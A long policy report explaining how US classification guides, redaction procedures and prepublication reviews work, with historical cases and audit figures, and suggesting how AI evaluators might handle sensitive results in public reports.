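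Users also need to know when the classification period starts. In one of the U.S. Army's examples, a guide issued on July 4, 1997 makes a helicopter's maximum speed Secret for 15 years. When someone mentions the speed in a document written in October 2004, the speed still stays Secret only until July 4, 2012, 15 years after the guide first recorded it, not until 2019. If each new document restarted the period, officials could keep the speed secret indefinitely by continuing to write about it.

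Another column lists dissemination controls, which limit who may receive the information even among people cleared to see it. NOFORN, for example, means foreign nationals may not receive it. The next column covers controlled unclassified information, which doesn't qualify for classification but still needs some protection. The U.S. Army tutorial used an older label, For Official Use Only, for much the same purpose, and told writers to cite the legal exemption behind it, such as the one for trade secrets a company had shared in confidence. An AI guide could use a column like this to separate commercial secrets from dangerous details, as Anthropic did with its footnotes in 2026.

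The remarks column holds anything else the user needs, such as an exception or a reference to another guide. Army officials had learned to put such qualifications next to the entry. According to the tutorial, users often did not look up notes at the back of a guide, and engineers and testers seldom read the general instructions at the front.

#### The three enhancement statements

The Department of Defense requires three short notes, called enhancement statements, under each classified entry. "Value" explains why the information needs protecting, "Damage" describes what could happen if it got out, and "Unclassified" describes how to discuss the subject openly. The writer puts "N/A" for the last note if there is no safe way to discuss the subject.

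Here is how the sample missile's maximum range might look in the 2025 format. The element, the level and the unclassified wording come from the U.S. Army's sample, and the rest is invented for illustration.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Element of information | Maximum range of the missile |
| Classification | Secret |
| Reason | Military plans, weapons systems or operations |
| Declassification date | A stated date no more than 25 years away |
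| Dissemination controls | NOFORN |
| Remarks | The minimum range is unclassified |
| Value | Commanders rely on the missile reaching targets that believe themselves safe |
| Damage | An enemy could keep its aircraft just out of reach |
| Unclassified | The range is "in excess of 10 km" |

The "Unclassified" statement is probably the most useful of the three for public reporting, because it gives an author approved words to use in place of a deletion. Its value depends on how informative those words are. "In excess of 10 km" gives the reader a lower limit. In one of the Department of Defense's own examples, however, the protected item is an intelligence method more advanced than anything in academia or industry. The approved wording is that the agency seeks to make use of new and emerging technologies, which gives the public almost no information.

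#### Combinations of harmless items

Some entries cover facts that are harmless one at a time. In a U.S. Army example, a base's deployment dates are Confidential. An observer notices more supply activity, deliveries from several florists and large numbers of troops arriving, and concludes that a deployment is imminent. Each observation is unclassified, but together they reveal the protected date. The Army therefore advises guide writers to state the effect they want to prevent, so that users can recognize combinations the guide doesn't list.

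The sample missile guide has a more exact version of this rule. The U.S. Army treats the total number of missiles it plans to buy as Confidential, but declassifies each year's purchase when the budget goes to Congress. The final year's purchase is an exception, because anyone could add it to the earlier figures to get the total. Other production figures are unclassified only if nobody could use them to compute the total. An AI evaluator could need the same kind of rule if, for example, readers could work out a withheld score from a series of published averages.

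The two departments have slightly different rules for classifying a collection of information. The Department of Defense tells officials not to classify a collection merely because it gathers a lot of information in one place, unless they can describe the damage that disclosing it would cause. It also says the combination should reveal something new. The Code of Federal Regulations is looser, since a collection's completeness may be enough to justify classifying it, but a derivative classifier can do so on this ground only if a guide entry covers the collection.

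#### Finishing the guide

The remaining steps are mostly administrative. The writer adds a front section naming the approving official, the programs covered, a contact office and the procedure for challenging an entry. Subject experts and likely users should comment on the draft. If another organization classifies similar information at a different level, the officials responsible for both guides must know about the difference and address it accurately in each guide. The Department of Defense also wants the tables as a spreadsheet, so that software can read them. It requires a review of each guide at least every five years, and lets officials issue interim guidance by memorandum when a decision is urgent.

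### Reading entries from two guides

The U.S. Army's sample guide is dated September 1982, so it has neither enhancement statements nor a reason column. Its entries are still easy to follow. Several of them appear here in simplified wording:

| Element of information | Level | Protection ends | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | Secret | When the originating agency decides | "In excess of 10 km" is unclassified |
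| Which electronic countermeasures an enemy might use | Unclassified | | |
| Effects of those countermeasures, in numbers | Secret | When the originating agency decides | |
| Effects of those countermeasures, in words | Confidential | When the originating agency decides | "Degraded" or "affected", with no further detail, is unclassified |
| Date of an individual firing test | Confidential | On the date of the test | |

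Suppose an engineer drafts a public brochure stating that jamming cuts the missile's accuracy by an exact percentage. A reviewer looks up electronic countermeasures in the guide and finds that the type of jamming is unclassified but a number for its effect is Secret. Describing the effect in words, as in "jamming makes the missile miss most of its targets," is Confidential, so removing the number isn't enough. According to the guide's remarks, the brochure can safely say that jamming "degraded" the missile's performance. This wording is vague but still reveals that jamming works to some extent, and the reviewer never had to estimate the damage to national security.

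Another of the sample's notes, on features that protect the missile against jamming, shows how following a guide can mislead readers. An author may state openly that such a feature is "effective" against a specific threat, but a statement that reveals a lack of effectiveness is Confidential. This is a results-dependent item, meaning a detail that is safe to publish only under some test results. The rule makes sense for each sentence alone, but if the Army regularly announced its successes, readers could guess that silence meant failure. If it announced only some successes, the public would get a flattering picture of the missile. Evaluators would have the same problem if they published only the tests that an AI safeguard passed.

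The Department of Energy's historical guide has a narrower purpose. Reviewers use it to decide which National Security Information stays classified after 25 years. These four entries, again in simplified wording, come from its chapter on the security of nuclear sites and materials:

| Topic | Information | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10.3.1 | Generic description of ways to disperse radioactive material, such as fire or explosives | Declassified |
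| 2.10.3.2 | Other details of methods for starting a highly significant dispersal | Retain classification [25X2; EV] until the methods are no longer useful to an adversary |
| 2.11.2.1 | Questions chosen to extract information from malefactors, listed without elaboration | Declassified |
| 2.11.2.2 | The same questions with elaboration | Retain classification [25X2; EV] until the information no longer benefits a malefactor |

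The code in brackets has three parts. "25X" means the information is exempt from automatic declassification at 25 years. "2" identifies the exemption, which covers information that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. "EV" means the protection ends with an event, which a note under the entry describes. Other entries give a number of years, such as "40", instead of "EV".

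A reviewer with an old report on nuclear threats could therefore release a bare list of interview questions but not an explanation of how to use them. METR and Anthropic had no such rule for checklists and survey questions, which may be why the questions appeared in some of their reports and not in others. The Energy entries also have weaknesses. "Elaboration" is open to interpretation, and an outsider could hardly verify when information is "no longer useful to an adversary." The same chapter sets a better end point for details of a working security system, which stay classified until the department stops using the system.

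Elsewhere in the guide, officials explain a vague test with an example. The chapter on leaks protects information that would "materially assist" an adversary in finding classified facts that have already been published. According to the Department of Energy, the statement that the *New York Times* published classified information in 1965 doesn't meet this test, because a year of newspapers is too much to search. Adding the month, subject, title or author might narrow the search enough that an adversary would probably find the article, and the statement would then need protection. A reviewer who has read this example can judge other cases by asking how much searching a detail would save.

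The guide also has a rule for information it doesn't list. Safeguards and security information in records at least 25 years old is unclassified if no entry covers it and it isn't nuclear information protected by statute. A reviewer with doubts should refer it to headquarters. New nuclear information that no guide covers, however, stays protected until the director decides. The age of the information probably explains much of the difference. Most old security plans are no longer useful to an attacker, but a new test result may reveal something that nobody has yet assessed.

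## How a protected report becomes a publishable one

Department of Energy reviewers follow a written procedure to turn a classified report into a public one. Most of it is in the department's Order 475.2B, *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), which has attachments on who reviews a document and how they mark and remove the protected passages.

Order 475.2B still seems to be in force. The department revised or cancelled about 58 directives in the summer of 2026, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), which doesn't list them. But the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), a security order approved on August 5, cites the current version of 475.2B and does not include it among the orders it cancels. One of the cancelled orders, 471.6, contained marking rules that 475.2B relies on, so reviewers now have to find those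 rules elsewhere.

### Who may review

A redacted version needs two reviewers who know the subject. The first can be a derivative classifier or a derivative declassifier, but the second must be a derivative declassifier and a different person. Derivative declassifiers are officials with authority to declassify documents in particular subject areas. New declassifiers take an exam and practice on actual or simulated documents, then retrain every two years.

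The Department of Energy does not penalize reviewers for mistakes if they acted within their authority and read the guide reasonably. This probably helps the public as well as the reviewers, because a reviewer who expected punishment for releasing a borderline sentence would have good reason to cut every borderline sentence.

Derivative classifiers can't prepare the public version of a Restricted Data document on their own, and the document may still be classified after the nuclear information is removed. If the remaining text contains National Security Information, the Code of Federal Regulations requires someone to mark it again, portion by portion, and add instructions for when the protection ends.

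A complete chapter marked unclassified needs a new review before it can be taken from a classified report and shown to the public, though colleagues can use it without further checks. Testimony to Congress in a classified subject area also needs a new review before its public release.

### From guide entry to bracket

The reviewer compares each passage with the current guide. If a guide has lapsed and nothing has replaced it, the reviewer may still use its unclassified entries to show that a fact is unclassified. If two entries conflict, or the reviewer can't work out which applies, the reviewer asks the local classification office. Until the office answers, everyone protects the document at the highest level it might need.

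Here is how this might work with three invented sentences about the Army's imaginary missile, using entries from its sample guide:

| Draft sentence | What the guide protects | After deletion | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The crew fired the missile on March 3." | The date, but only until the day of the test | No change | No change |
| "Its maximum range is 14 km." | The maximum range | "Its maximum range is [deleted]." | "Its maximum range is in excess of 10 km." |
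| "Noise jamming cut its accuracy by 60 percent." | The effect of jamming, in numbers or in words | "Noise jamming [deleted]." | "Noise jamming degraded its performance." |

Matching is easier if the author has marked the document. In portion marking, the author puts a short code, such as U for unclassified or S//RD for Secret Restricted Data, before each paragraph or other section. Authors must do this for National Security Information. For Restricted Data, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a mark only on the title or subject and lets each agency decide about the rest. A reviewer may therefore get a nuclear report that doesn't show which paragraphs are sensitive.

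The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) recommended that the department require portion marking, which labels each passage with its classification, and have classifiers cite the guide paragraphs behind their decisions. A later reviewer could quickly find the affected passages when a guide changed. The department had argued that guides were a better way to instruct derivative classifiers. The council replied that this did not address the ease of declassification, which seems right, since a reviewer can't tell from a guide where in a 200-page report the sensitive facts are. An AI evaluator could mark passages with little effort while writing, when they still remember which test each sentence came from.

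Portion marks don't work for a compilation, where the collection is classified but the individual facts may not be. The Department of Energy forbids portion marks on such a document and requires a warning that nobody may use it as a source for classifying another one. If each paragraph had its own mark, a reader could copy out the ones marked unclassified until most of the collection was public.

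The reviewer next brackets or boxes the protected passages. The marks must be in erasable pencil on paper, or reversible on a computer, so that the two reviewers can easily settle their differences. The brackets must cover enough text that nobody can reconstruct the protected information from what is left. Suppose a guide protects the identity of the coolant in a military reactor, and a report states that the reactor "uses liquid sodium, which burns on contact with water". If the reviewer brackets only "liquid sodium", a chemist will have a good idea what the coolant is. The bracket should therefore include the clause about burning, even though that fact about sodium is in chemistry textbooks.

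The Department of Energy allows reviewers to bracket unclassified text only when it is "inextricably intertwined" with something classified. Without this limit, reviewers could easily bracket a whole paragraph to protect one number.

### Second review and removal

The second reviewer checks the brackets and can change them. If a member of the public requested the document and the first reviewer found classified information in it, the department's Office of Classification conducts the second review. The office consults any other agency whose information might be in the document, and records a legal exemption and a responsible official for each bracketed passage. Anthropic's 2026 footnotes similarly gave a reason for each redaction but, as far as METR's account shows, did not name anyone responsible for it.

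In 1995 an experienced declassifier could review about 200 pages a day, according to the National Research Council, which assumed that the second reviewer could work twice as fast. At those rates, reviewing the department's estimated 280 million classified pages twice would have taken almost 9,000 person-years and cost around $900 million. The work seems manageable for a single AI report, since a 200-page system card would take the first reviewer a day and the second half a day. New results in biology would probably take longer to review than old files on familiar subjects, but the review would still cost little compared with running the tests.

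Redaction comes only after both reviewers agree. The Department of Energy defines it as the irretrievable removal of the bracketed text, and its procedure for paper is very literal:

1. Copy the bracketed document.
2. Cut the bracketed passages out of the copy and destroy the pieces.
3. Line through the classification markings that no longer apply.
4. Photocopy the pages.
5. If the public requested the document, show how much text is missing at each place, where technically feasible.
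6. Label the result as a redacted version, and give it a new report number if the original had one.
7. Have another person compare it with the bracketed version to confirm that every marked passage is gone.

For an electronic copy, the approved method is to scan the redacted paper and save the scan as a PDF, because a scan can't capture words that someone has cut out of the page.

### Deleting, rewriting or moving to an addendum

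The redaction procedure covers only deletion. An agency can also rewrite a passage in less detail or move the protected information to a separate classified addendum.

Deletion leaves the rest of the original wording intact, which historians want and courts may need. The reviewer needs little knowledge of the subject beyond what it takes to apply the guide, and readers can see where text was removed. But readers learn very little from a gap, and a report with many gaps may no longer make a coherent argument.

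Rewriting a sensitive passage usually leaves readers with more information than deleting it. The Department of Defense's enhancement statements provide approved wording, but someone still has to fit it to the passage. The new sentence could mislead readers even if it protects the secret, so someone who understands the result should write it, and a reviewer should check it like any other new text. The report should also show that the passage has been changed. Otherwise, readers might take a vague phrase like "degraded its performance" for the most precise result the testers had.

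When classified details go in an addendum, the author writes the main text for the public from the start. This informs the public and, as the Code of Federal Regulations notes, makes documents simpler to handle, since staff can circulate the main text without the precautions the addendum needs. The National Research Council favored addenda or tear-off sheets when only a small part of a document was classified. Where an author couldn't separate out the classified material, it recommended a full unclassified version of any significant document of widespread public interest.

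Readers learn almost nothing from a report that follows the format perfectly but puts all its evidence in the private addendum. Such a report might state that a model poses little biological risk without publishing any of the supporting results. Planning for release works only if the author also decides which evidence the public version can include to support its conclusion, perhaps as a range or a comparison with human experts.

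An addendum is probably the best default for a new AI evaluation report, because the tester knows from the start that the public will want to read it. Rewriting suits an isolated score or a description of a method. Deletion is best kept for passages that nobody can describe safely, and for documents written before anyone planned to publish them.

### Why declassified does not mean cleared

A report with no classified information left in it can still contain a contractor's trade secrets, personal details or export-controlled technical data that may keep it from being published. Declassification settles only whether disclosure would harm national security enough to justify classification. After the Energy Department's Office of Classification reviews a document requested under the Freedom of Information Act, it returns the document to the originating office, which looks for unclassified information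 that is exempt from release.

The Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019) requires a separate review of any official information about military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department before its release, even if the information was never classified.

The Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014) describes two parts of this review. In the security review, officials look for classified and controlled information, and for harmless details that could reveal something sensitive in combination. In the policy review, they check that the text doesn't conflict with established government policies or programs. (The 2014 text had an expiry date in August 2024, but the Department of Defense's *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024) still cited the instruction,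 as amended, that November.)

The review has four possible outcomes:

- Officials clear the text.
- They clear it with recommendations, which the author may ignore.
- They clear it as amended, which makes the changes binding. Red brackets show what the author must delete, and officials supply substitute wording when possible.
- They refuse clearance.

An author who doesn't make the binding changes loses the clearance. Authors can appeal within 60 days and must give a basis for releasing the information.

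Officials accept only the full, final text. They ask for technical papers at least 15 working days before the author needs clearance, and for books at least 30. An abstract published before its paper needs separate clearance, which doesn't cover the paper. AI developers often announce a model in both a blog post and a system card, and the blog post could disclose a figure that reviewers had removed from the system card.

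The security review would suit an AI evaluator better than the policy review, which could easily become a way to suppress unwelcome findings. The Defense Department seems to recognize this problem. It exempts its inspector general from policy review because the office is meant to be independent, although the office may submit material for security review. Students and teachers at military schools can also publish work that disagrees with official policy if they describe the policy accurately, disclose nothing protected and don't jeopardize the department's interests. METR's informal understanding with Anthropic in 2025 made much the same distinction.

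### The "no comment" policy

Sometimes classified information is already public because someone leaked it or an outsider worked it out. The Energy Department's "no comment" policy bars anyone with access to nuclear secrets from confirming that such information is classified or accurate, and from adding to it.

The Code of Federal Regulations explains that commenting on a publication can do more damage than the publication itself. There may be hundreds of articles about bomb design, most of them wrong. If a weapons scientist says that one is accurate, or that it should never have been published, a foreign government learns which article to study.

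The policy works only if officials also decline to comment on false reports. If they denied every false report and declined to comment on the true ones, reporters would soon learn to take "no comment" as confirmation. The regulations therefore cover information that a person only suspects is classified.

Under the policy, a reviewer also can't leave a passage unredacted simply because a newspaper has printed the same fact, since the report would confirm it. Any document that takes potentially classified information from the open literature needs its own classification review. The Department of Energy's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process*, which covers people who have had access to classified intelligence, likewise states that official information in the public domain is not automatically approved for release.

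An AI evaluator might want a narrow version of this rule. Suppose a forum user posts ten prompts that supposedly get past a model's refusals on biological weapons, and a journalist asks the evaluator which of them work. A truthful answer would save attackers from having to try all ten. But a broad rule would leave false claims about AI models uncorrected, so "no comment" makes more sense for particular prompts and protocols than for the overall level of danger.

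### The Smyth Report

The US government faced most of these problems at once in August 1945. On August 12, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, newspapers carried the first accounts of an official report on how American scientists had developed the atomic bomb. In 1944, while the Manhattan Project was still secret, its head, General Leslie Groves, had asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write the report. Princeton University Press published the Smyth Report, as it is usually called, under the title *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945).

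Despite its secrecy, the Manhattan Project published an official account because many people had worked on the bomb, and reporters would question them as soon as the news came out. Project workers could all discuss what was in the account and nothing more. In the foreword, Groves wrote that the report contained all the scientific information that could be released at the time without endangering national security. He warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

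#### The release rules

Smyth worked with Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, and they had written rules for what could go in. A fact first had to be worth publishing. It qualified if it was important for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or if it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists. It also had to be safe enough, and it could meet this test in any of several ways:

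- Competent scientists already generally knew it.
- They could deduce or guess it from what they knew, plus the news that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- A group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

These rules are criteria rather than guide entries, so someone still had to judge each fact. But the last one is unusually concrete because it specifies the adversary's staff, equipment and schedule, while modern defense officials ask how much time a disclosure would save an adversary. It would be fairly easy to adapt for AI evaluators, who might publish an elicitation method if three competent engineers with ordinary access to the model could find it in a month.

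The second rule accounts for what the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed. Before August 1945, a foreign physicist couldn't be sure that a bomb was possible. Afterward everyone knew it was, and many details became easier to guess.

#### What the rules let through

The report explained nuclear fission and chain reactions, described several methods of separating uranium isotopes, and stated that reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. It also mentioned the idea of firing one piece of bomb material into another, as in a gun. It left out implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives that the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb, and did not reveal what the barriers in the gaseous diffusion plants were made of.

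The selection gave readers a somewhat distorted picture. Scientists had published much of the basic physics before the war, so the rules allowed it. A lot of the chemistry, metallurgy and explosives work was new and directly useful to a bomb maker, so it stayed secret. Someone who read only the Smyth Report could conclude that physicists had built the bomb almost by themselves. Smyth acknowledged in the preface that secrecy had affected the report's general emphasis as well as its details. An AI report could be distorted in the same way if, for example, scores on harmless multiple-choice questions are publishable and the results of realistic laboratory tests are not.

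#### The missing passage

The government first issued the report in a small lithographed edition. The Princeton edition, published in September, omitted a passage on reactor poisoning that had appeared in the first.

A reactor is "poisoned" when the products of fission absorb too many of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The Manhattan Project discovered how serious this could be in September 1944, when the first large reactor at Hanford started up and shut itself down within a day. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that builds up while a reactor runs and absorbs neutrons extremely well. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont had built the reactor with more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, so the operators were able to overcome the poisoning by loading extra uranium. A country that didn't know about the problem might have built its first reactor with no room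 for more fuel.

The passage looks like a doubtful case under the release rules. A strong physicist might have predicted the effect, but a college laboratory had no reactor to observe it at that scale. There was a reasonable argument for leaving it out of the first edition.

Removing the passage from the second edition probably did more harm than good. The lithographed copies were already public, so anyone who compared the two editions could see which of the report's many technical details the government thought important enough to remove. Soviet editors reportedly noticed the difference and included the passage in their Russian translation, published in 1946. The "no comment" policy is meant to prevent this kind of harm.

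Once a sensitive passage is public, it is often safer to leave it in place. An exception might be an extremely dangerous passage that few people have seen, since removing it would at least stop new readers from finding it. AI developers revise system cards after publication, and web archives may keep the earlier versions, so a quiet deletion today would be even easier to spot than one was in 1945.

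### How redactions fail

Comparing editions is one of several ways in which readers can recover protected information.

#### Recoverable text

The crudest redaction failure is to cover text without removing it. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over several passages, but the text was still in the file. Reporters copied it into a blank document and learned that prosecutors had accused Manafort of lying about sharing polling data with a Russian associate.

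A reviewer can find this mistake by doing what the reporters did, or by searching the finished file for words that should have been removed. The file may also contain tracked changes, comments and earlier drafts. Charts need checking as well, because a PDF may store a graph as coordinates, and a reader can use these to calculate fairly exact scores even after someone has deleted the numbers printed beside the points.

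The Energy Department prevents all of this by cutting with scissors and scanning the pages, but the scans are hard to search and awkward for people who use screen readers. An AI evaluator could instead delete the passages from the source file, export a new copy and check that copy for any remaining traces of them.

#### Mismatched versions

Two reviewers may redact the same document differently. If one deletes the name of a site from a sentence and the other deletes what happened there, a reader with both copies can reconstruct the whole sentence. This is a realistic risk, since the National Research Council heard anecdotal evidence that officials applying the same guidance could reach startlingly different conclusions.

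Some of the Energy Department's rules reduce the risk. Reviewers must copy another agency's brackets exactly. When someone requests a declassification review of information that the department has reviewed in the past two years, it can give them the earlier result instead of reviewing the information again. The department also enters released documents in OpenNet, a public database where reviewers can look for earlier versions.

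AI evaluations are especially prone to this problem because several organizations may describe the same test. A developer might withhold the number of attempts a model needed while an outside tester publishes it. Readers can also sometimes calculate a withheld score from published totals. Before publishing, an evaluator should compare the draft with every other public account of the test, including the developer's blog posts and any academic paper.

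#### Revealing context

The size of a deletion and the words around it can reveal what was removed. In 2004 the cryptographers David Naccache and Claire Whelan examined a declassified intelligence briefing for President George W. Bush, in which an official had blacked out one word in a sentence about a foreign intelligence service. They identified the typeface and used a computer to find more than 1,500 dictionary words that would fit the gap. But the word before the gap was "an", so the missing word had to begin with a vowel sound, and most of the remaining candidates made no sense in the sentence. Naccache and Whelan settled on "Egyptian".

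This complicates the Energy Department's rule that reviewers should show how much text they removed. The public benefits from knowing whether a cut took out a word or a page, but an exact gap helps people guess short deletions. A standard label such as "[one word deleted]" reveals less than a black bar of the original width. The reviewer should also remove an "an" that comes just before a deletion, because it shows that the missing word starts with a vowel sound.

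Clues to a deleted passage can appear far from it, for instance in the table of contents, a footnote or the index. Reviewers sometimes add a clue themselves by writing the number of the relevant guide entry next to a passage. Someone who had the guide, or could work out how its entries were numbered, might use that number to identify the subject, so the Department of Energy requires reviewers to put it inside the brackets, where it is deleted with the text.

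The final comparison in the Energy Department's procedure would catch a bracketed word that someone forgot to remove, but it might miss these clues. The reviewer has just read the secret version and may not notice how easy the answer is to guess. An evaluator could also ask a specialist who hasn't seen the original to fill in the blanks in the public version.

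## How accurate and current guides stay in practice

Auditors who checked the Energy Department's classification work have found errors in anywhere from 0.16 to 73 percent of documents. The low figure includes only documents with the wrong classification, while the high one also includes those with faulty markings, such as a missing end date. None of these audits used a random sample, so all the rates are rough.

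### Documents with the wrong classification

The low figure comes from *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO analyzed 34 inspections that the Energy Department conducted at its own sites between 2000 and 2005. The department's inspectors reviewed 12,170 documents, almost a quarter of a million pages, and concluded that 20 of the documents were misclassified. They found no errors in 25 of the inspections.

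GAO had nobody who could judge nuclear secrets, so it relied on the inspectors' verdicts. The inspectors seem to have been well qualified. Many had more than 20 years of experience, and the team that went to Los Alamos included someone who had worked on weapon design.

GAO mainly criticized how the inspectors got their documents. At Los Alamos, they could enter any vault or library and pick what they wanted, except for two very sensitive kinds of weapons document. At a service center in Albuquerque, they chose from documents that site officials had already selected. The inspectors found five errors in 449 documents at Los Alamos and none in 840 at Albuquerque. A weapons laboratory also handles harder material, so the difference doesn't prove that the Albuquerque officials held back their worst files, but it shows why GAO wanted the department to choose documents more randomly and disclose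 its method.

The average also combines sites with very different error rates. At the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and the two Sandia sites), inspectors found ten errors in 1,032 documents, or about 1 percent. The rate at all other sites was about 0.09 percent. An AI evaluation report is probably more like a laboratory's work than a field office's files, because it contains new technical results, so 1 percent seems the better figure for planning.

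Most of the 20 misclassified documents were still classified, just at the wrong level or in the wrong category. The more serious mistake is to treat a classified document as unclassified. Inspectors found one such document, held in the technical library, among 135 new unclassified ones at Los Alamos, and two among just over 170 at Sandia, which is again about one in a hundred. An AI evaluator with that error rate who published 20 reports a year would release protected information about once every five years. Some authors may never have asked a classifier, though, in which case the guide wasn't at fault.

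### Faulty markings

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls Over the Department's Classification of National Security Information* (2014) reports a much higher error rate. Inspectors used their own judgment to choose 231 documents and emails from headquarters, Nevada and Sandia, and found errors in 65 percent. The review left out Restricted Data.

Only five of the 231 had the wrong classification, which is about 2 percent. Three were emails marked unclassified that had classified attachments. One email was marked classified but contained nothing classified, and one document had the wrong legal category. The other errors were in the markings:

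| Marking error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong instructions on when protection ends | 69 |
| No portion marks | 57 |
| Missing details of who classified the document, from what source and until when | 20 |

Classifiers therefore nearly always got the main question right. The marking errors still matter because missing portion marks make later reviews harder, and a wrong end date could cause information to be released too early.

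Some of these errors came from out-of-date instructions. In December 2011 the government had changed the code for information that could identify a human source. Two classifiers who should have used the new code told inspectors they hadn't heard of the change. At headquarters, users could set a default end date in the email software, and they didn't always change it to match the guide.

Three years later, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Followup Review of Controls Over the Department's Classification of National Security Information* (2017) found no critical errors in 232 documents and emails, meaning errors that could expose a document to people without the right clearance. Seventeen had major errors, such as too high a classification, and 153 had only marking errors. These 170 make up the 73 percent that had errors.

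Many of the errors at one site occurred because staff had used a template based on a single wrong example in the department's marking handbook. Officials replied that the handbook only illustrated the rules and that national directives took precedence. The inspectors answered that users should be able to rely on the handbook, which seems fair, since people copy examples more readily than they read directives. An AI guide with approved wording for public reports would carry the same risk, because one careless phrase could be copied into every report.

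### Protected pages in public archives

Since the late 1990s, Congress has required the Energy Department to report nuclear secrets that agencies released by mistake. The U.S. Code now requires a report every even-numbered year. Department reviewers searched declassified records at the National Archives to find these mistakes.

The counts below come from the Department of Energy's second (1999), twelfth, twenty-first and twenty-fifth (2007) reports on inadvertent releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, and from a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) account of an August 2006 report. The last column is calculated from the other two.

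| Report | Pages examined | Protected pages found | Protected pages per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, December 1999 | About 52 million | About 40 | 0.8 |
| Twelfth | About 1.28 million | 574 | 450 |
| Twenty-first, 2006 | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3.5 |
| August 2006 | More than 465,000 | 736 | 1,600 |
| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 300 |

The rates vary about 2,000-fold, presumably because some collections contain far more nuclear material than others. In July, FAS's *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) said the nine pages amounted to the lowest error rate the department had ever reported, although the 1999 figures give a lower one. The August report had one of the highest rates. These numbers couldn't show whether reviewers were improving.

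The reports also aren't a good test of Energy Department guides, because other agencies made the mistakes. The State Department and the National Archives had released all 515 documents in the 2007 report, and none of them belonged to the Energy Department. The reports mostly show what happens when people who aren't nuclear specialists review documents that mention nuclear weapons. An AI company would run a similar risk if its communications staff cleared a blog post about a biology test.

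Bad markings explain part of the problem. The Department of Energy found improper markings on 307 of the 515 documents, so reviewers may have had little warning of what was inside. But the National Archives had released all 137 documents in one Army collection from 1965, even though only 20 had faulty markings. The department said that training other agencies' reviewers was lowering the error rate, which is plausible, but the report gives no figures.

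### Whether reviewers agree with one another

An audit compares a classifier's decision with an inspector's, so it doesn't show whether two ordinary classifiers would independently reach the same answer. There seems to be no published test comparing how several reviewers classified the same text, which is surprising because consistency is one of the main reasons to have a guide.

The Department of Energy probably has the data for such a comparison. To qualify, a classifier at headquarters takes a test on each guide they will use. They read set sentences or paragraphs, choose the level, category and end date, and cite the guide entry that supports their answer. In the five years before its 2022 review, the department graded 2,679 of these tests, taken by more than 700 people. It reported no pass rates or breakdown by question. A list of the passages people most often got wrong would show which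 entries need rewriting.

Experienced people can evidently read the same guidance differently. At the Kansas City weapons plant, inspectors reviewed 29 documents and reported that two were misclassified. Plant officials appealed, and according to GAO, the department's Office of Classification agreed with them that the original classifications were right.

The other is a case at Los Alamos, described in the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022). An employee had reviewed and marked five documents without the required training or appointment. An authorized classifier later checked all five and agreed with every decision. This could mean that a good guide matters more than formal qualification, but five documents are a small sample, and the classifier may have known the employee's decisions. The employee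 had also taken a course on classifying emails, so wasn't a complete novice.

The employee had apparently acted in good faith. A manager had shown them an unofficial list of classifiers that included the employee's name. Individual divisions kept such lists because they thought they could maintain them better than the classification office could. The employee told investigators that they skipped the annual security training and went straight to the test. The laboratory's yearly check of classification decisions was unlikely to catch the problem because it left out many internal documents, including the kind this employee reviewed.

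The 2014 inspectors had noticed a similar gap. About 90 percent of the classification decisions that the department's intelligence office reported were in emails, but its own checks covered only around 140 finished intelligence reports. To learn how well a guide was working, an AI evaluator would have to sample blog posts, slides and answers to journalists as well as system cards.

### The five-yearly review

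Obama's order requires agencies to review all their classification guidance every five years. The Department of Defense tells its reviewers to check whether each guide still fits the technology, conflicts with another guide, reaches its users in time, and accounts for new threats. It suggests reviewing a fifth of the guides each year to spread out the work.

These reviews have had very uneven results. In the 2012 round, agencies reviewed 3,103 guides and cancelled or consolidated 869, according to the National Archives. The Energy Department cancelled unnecessary guides, removed duplicate material and reduced the number of subjects exempt from automatic declassification. The department had more than 300 guides in 2006 and 123 when its 2022 review began, although it may have counted local guides differently in the two years.

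The 2022 review changed very little. Among the department's 3,374 National Security Information topics, reviewers recommended:

- longer protection for 12 topics
- shorter protection for none
- new exemptions from automatic declassification for six
- removing the exemption from two.

They also recommended cancelling one guide. The Department of Energy didn't report any wording that had confused users, so the best public evidence on wording is still the faulty handbook example.

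One explanation is that the guides were already up to date. The department revises them between the five-yearly reviews, and their number rose from 123 to 128 during this one. But each guide's main author did the first check of its topics, and authors may be slow to see faults in their own work. Also, every change to a topic's duration made it longer.

The department says that declassification decisions usually begin with a challenge from someone who uses the guide. Users may therefore do more than the formal review to remove entries that no longer need protection, but they have to know how to object. In 2014, 12 of the 37 classifiers whom inspectors interviewed didn't know the rules for a formal challenge outside their own organization, though they did know to ask their local classification officer.

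### Whether a guide could keep up with AI

Five years is far too long for an AI guide. Less than a year after METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, the company was already using Claude Mythos 5, so a guide written for the older model could have been out of date. It might still protect a method that was already common knowledge, or lack an entry for a new ability.

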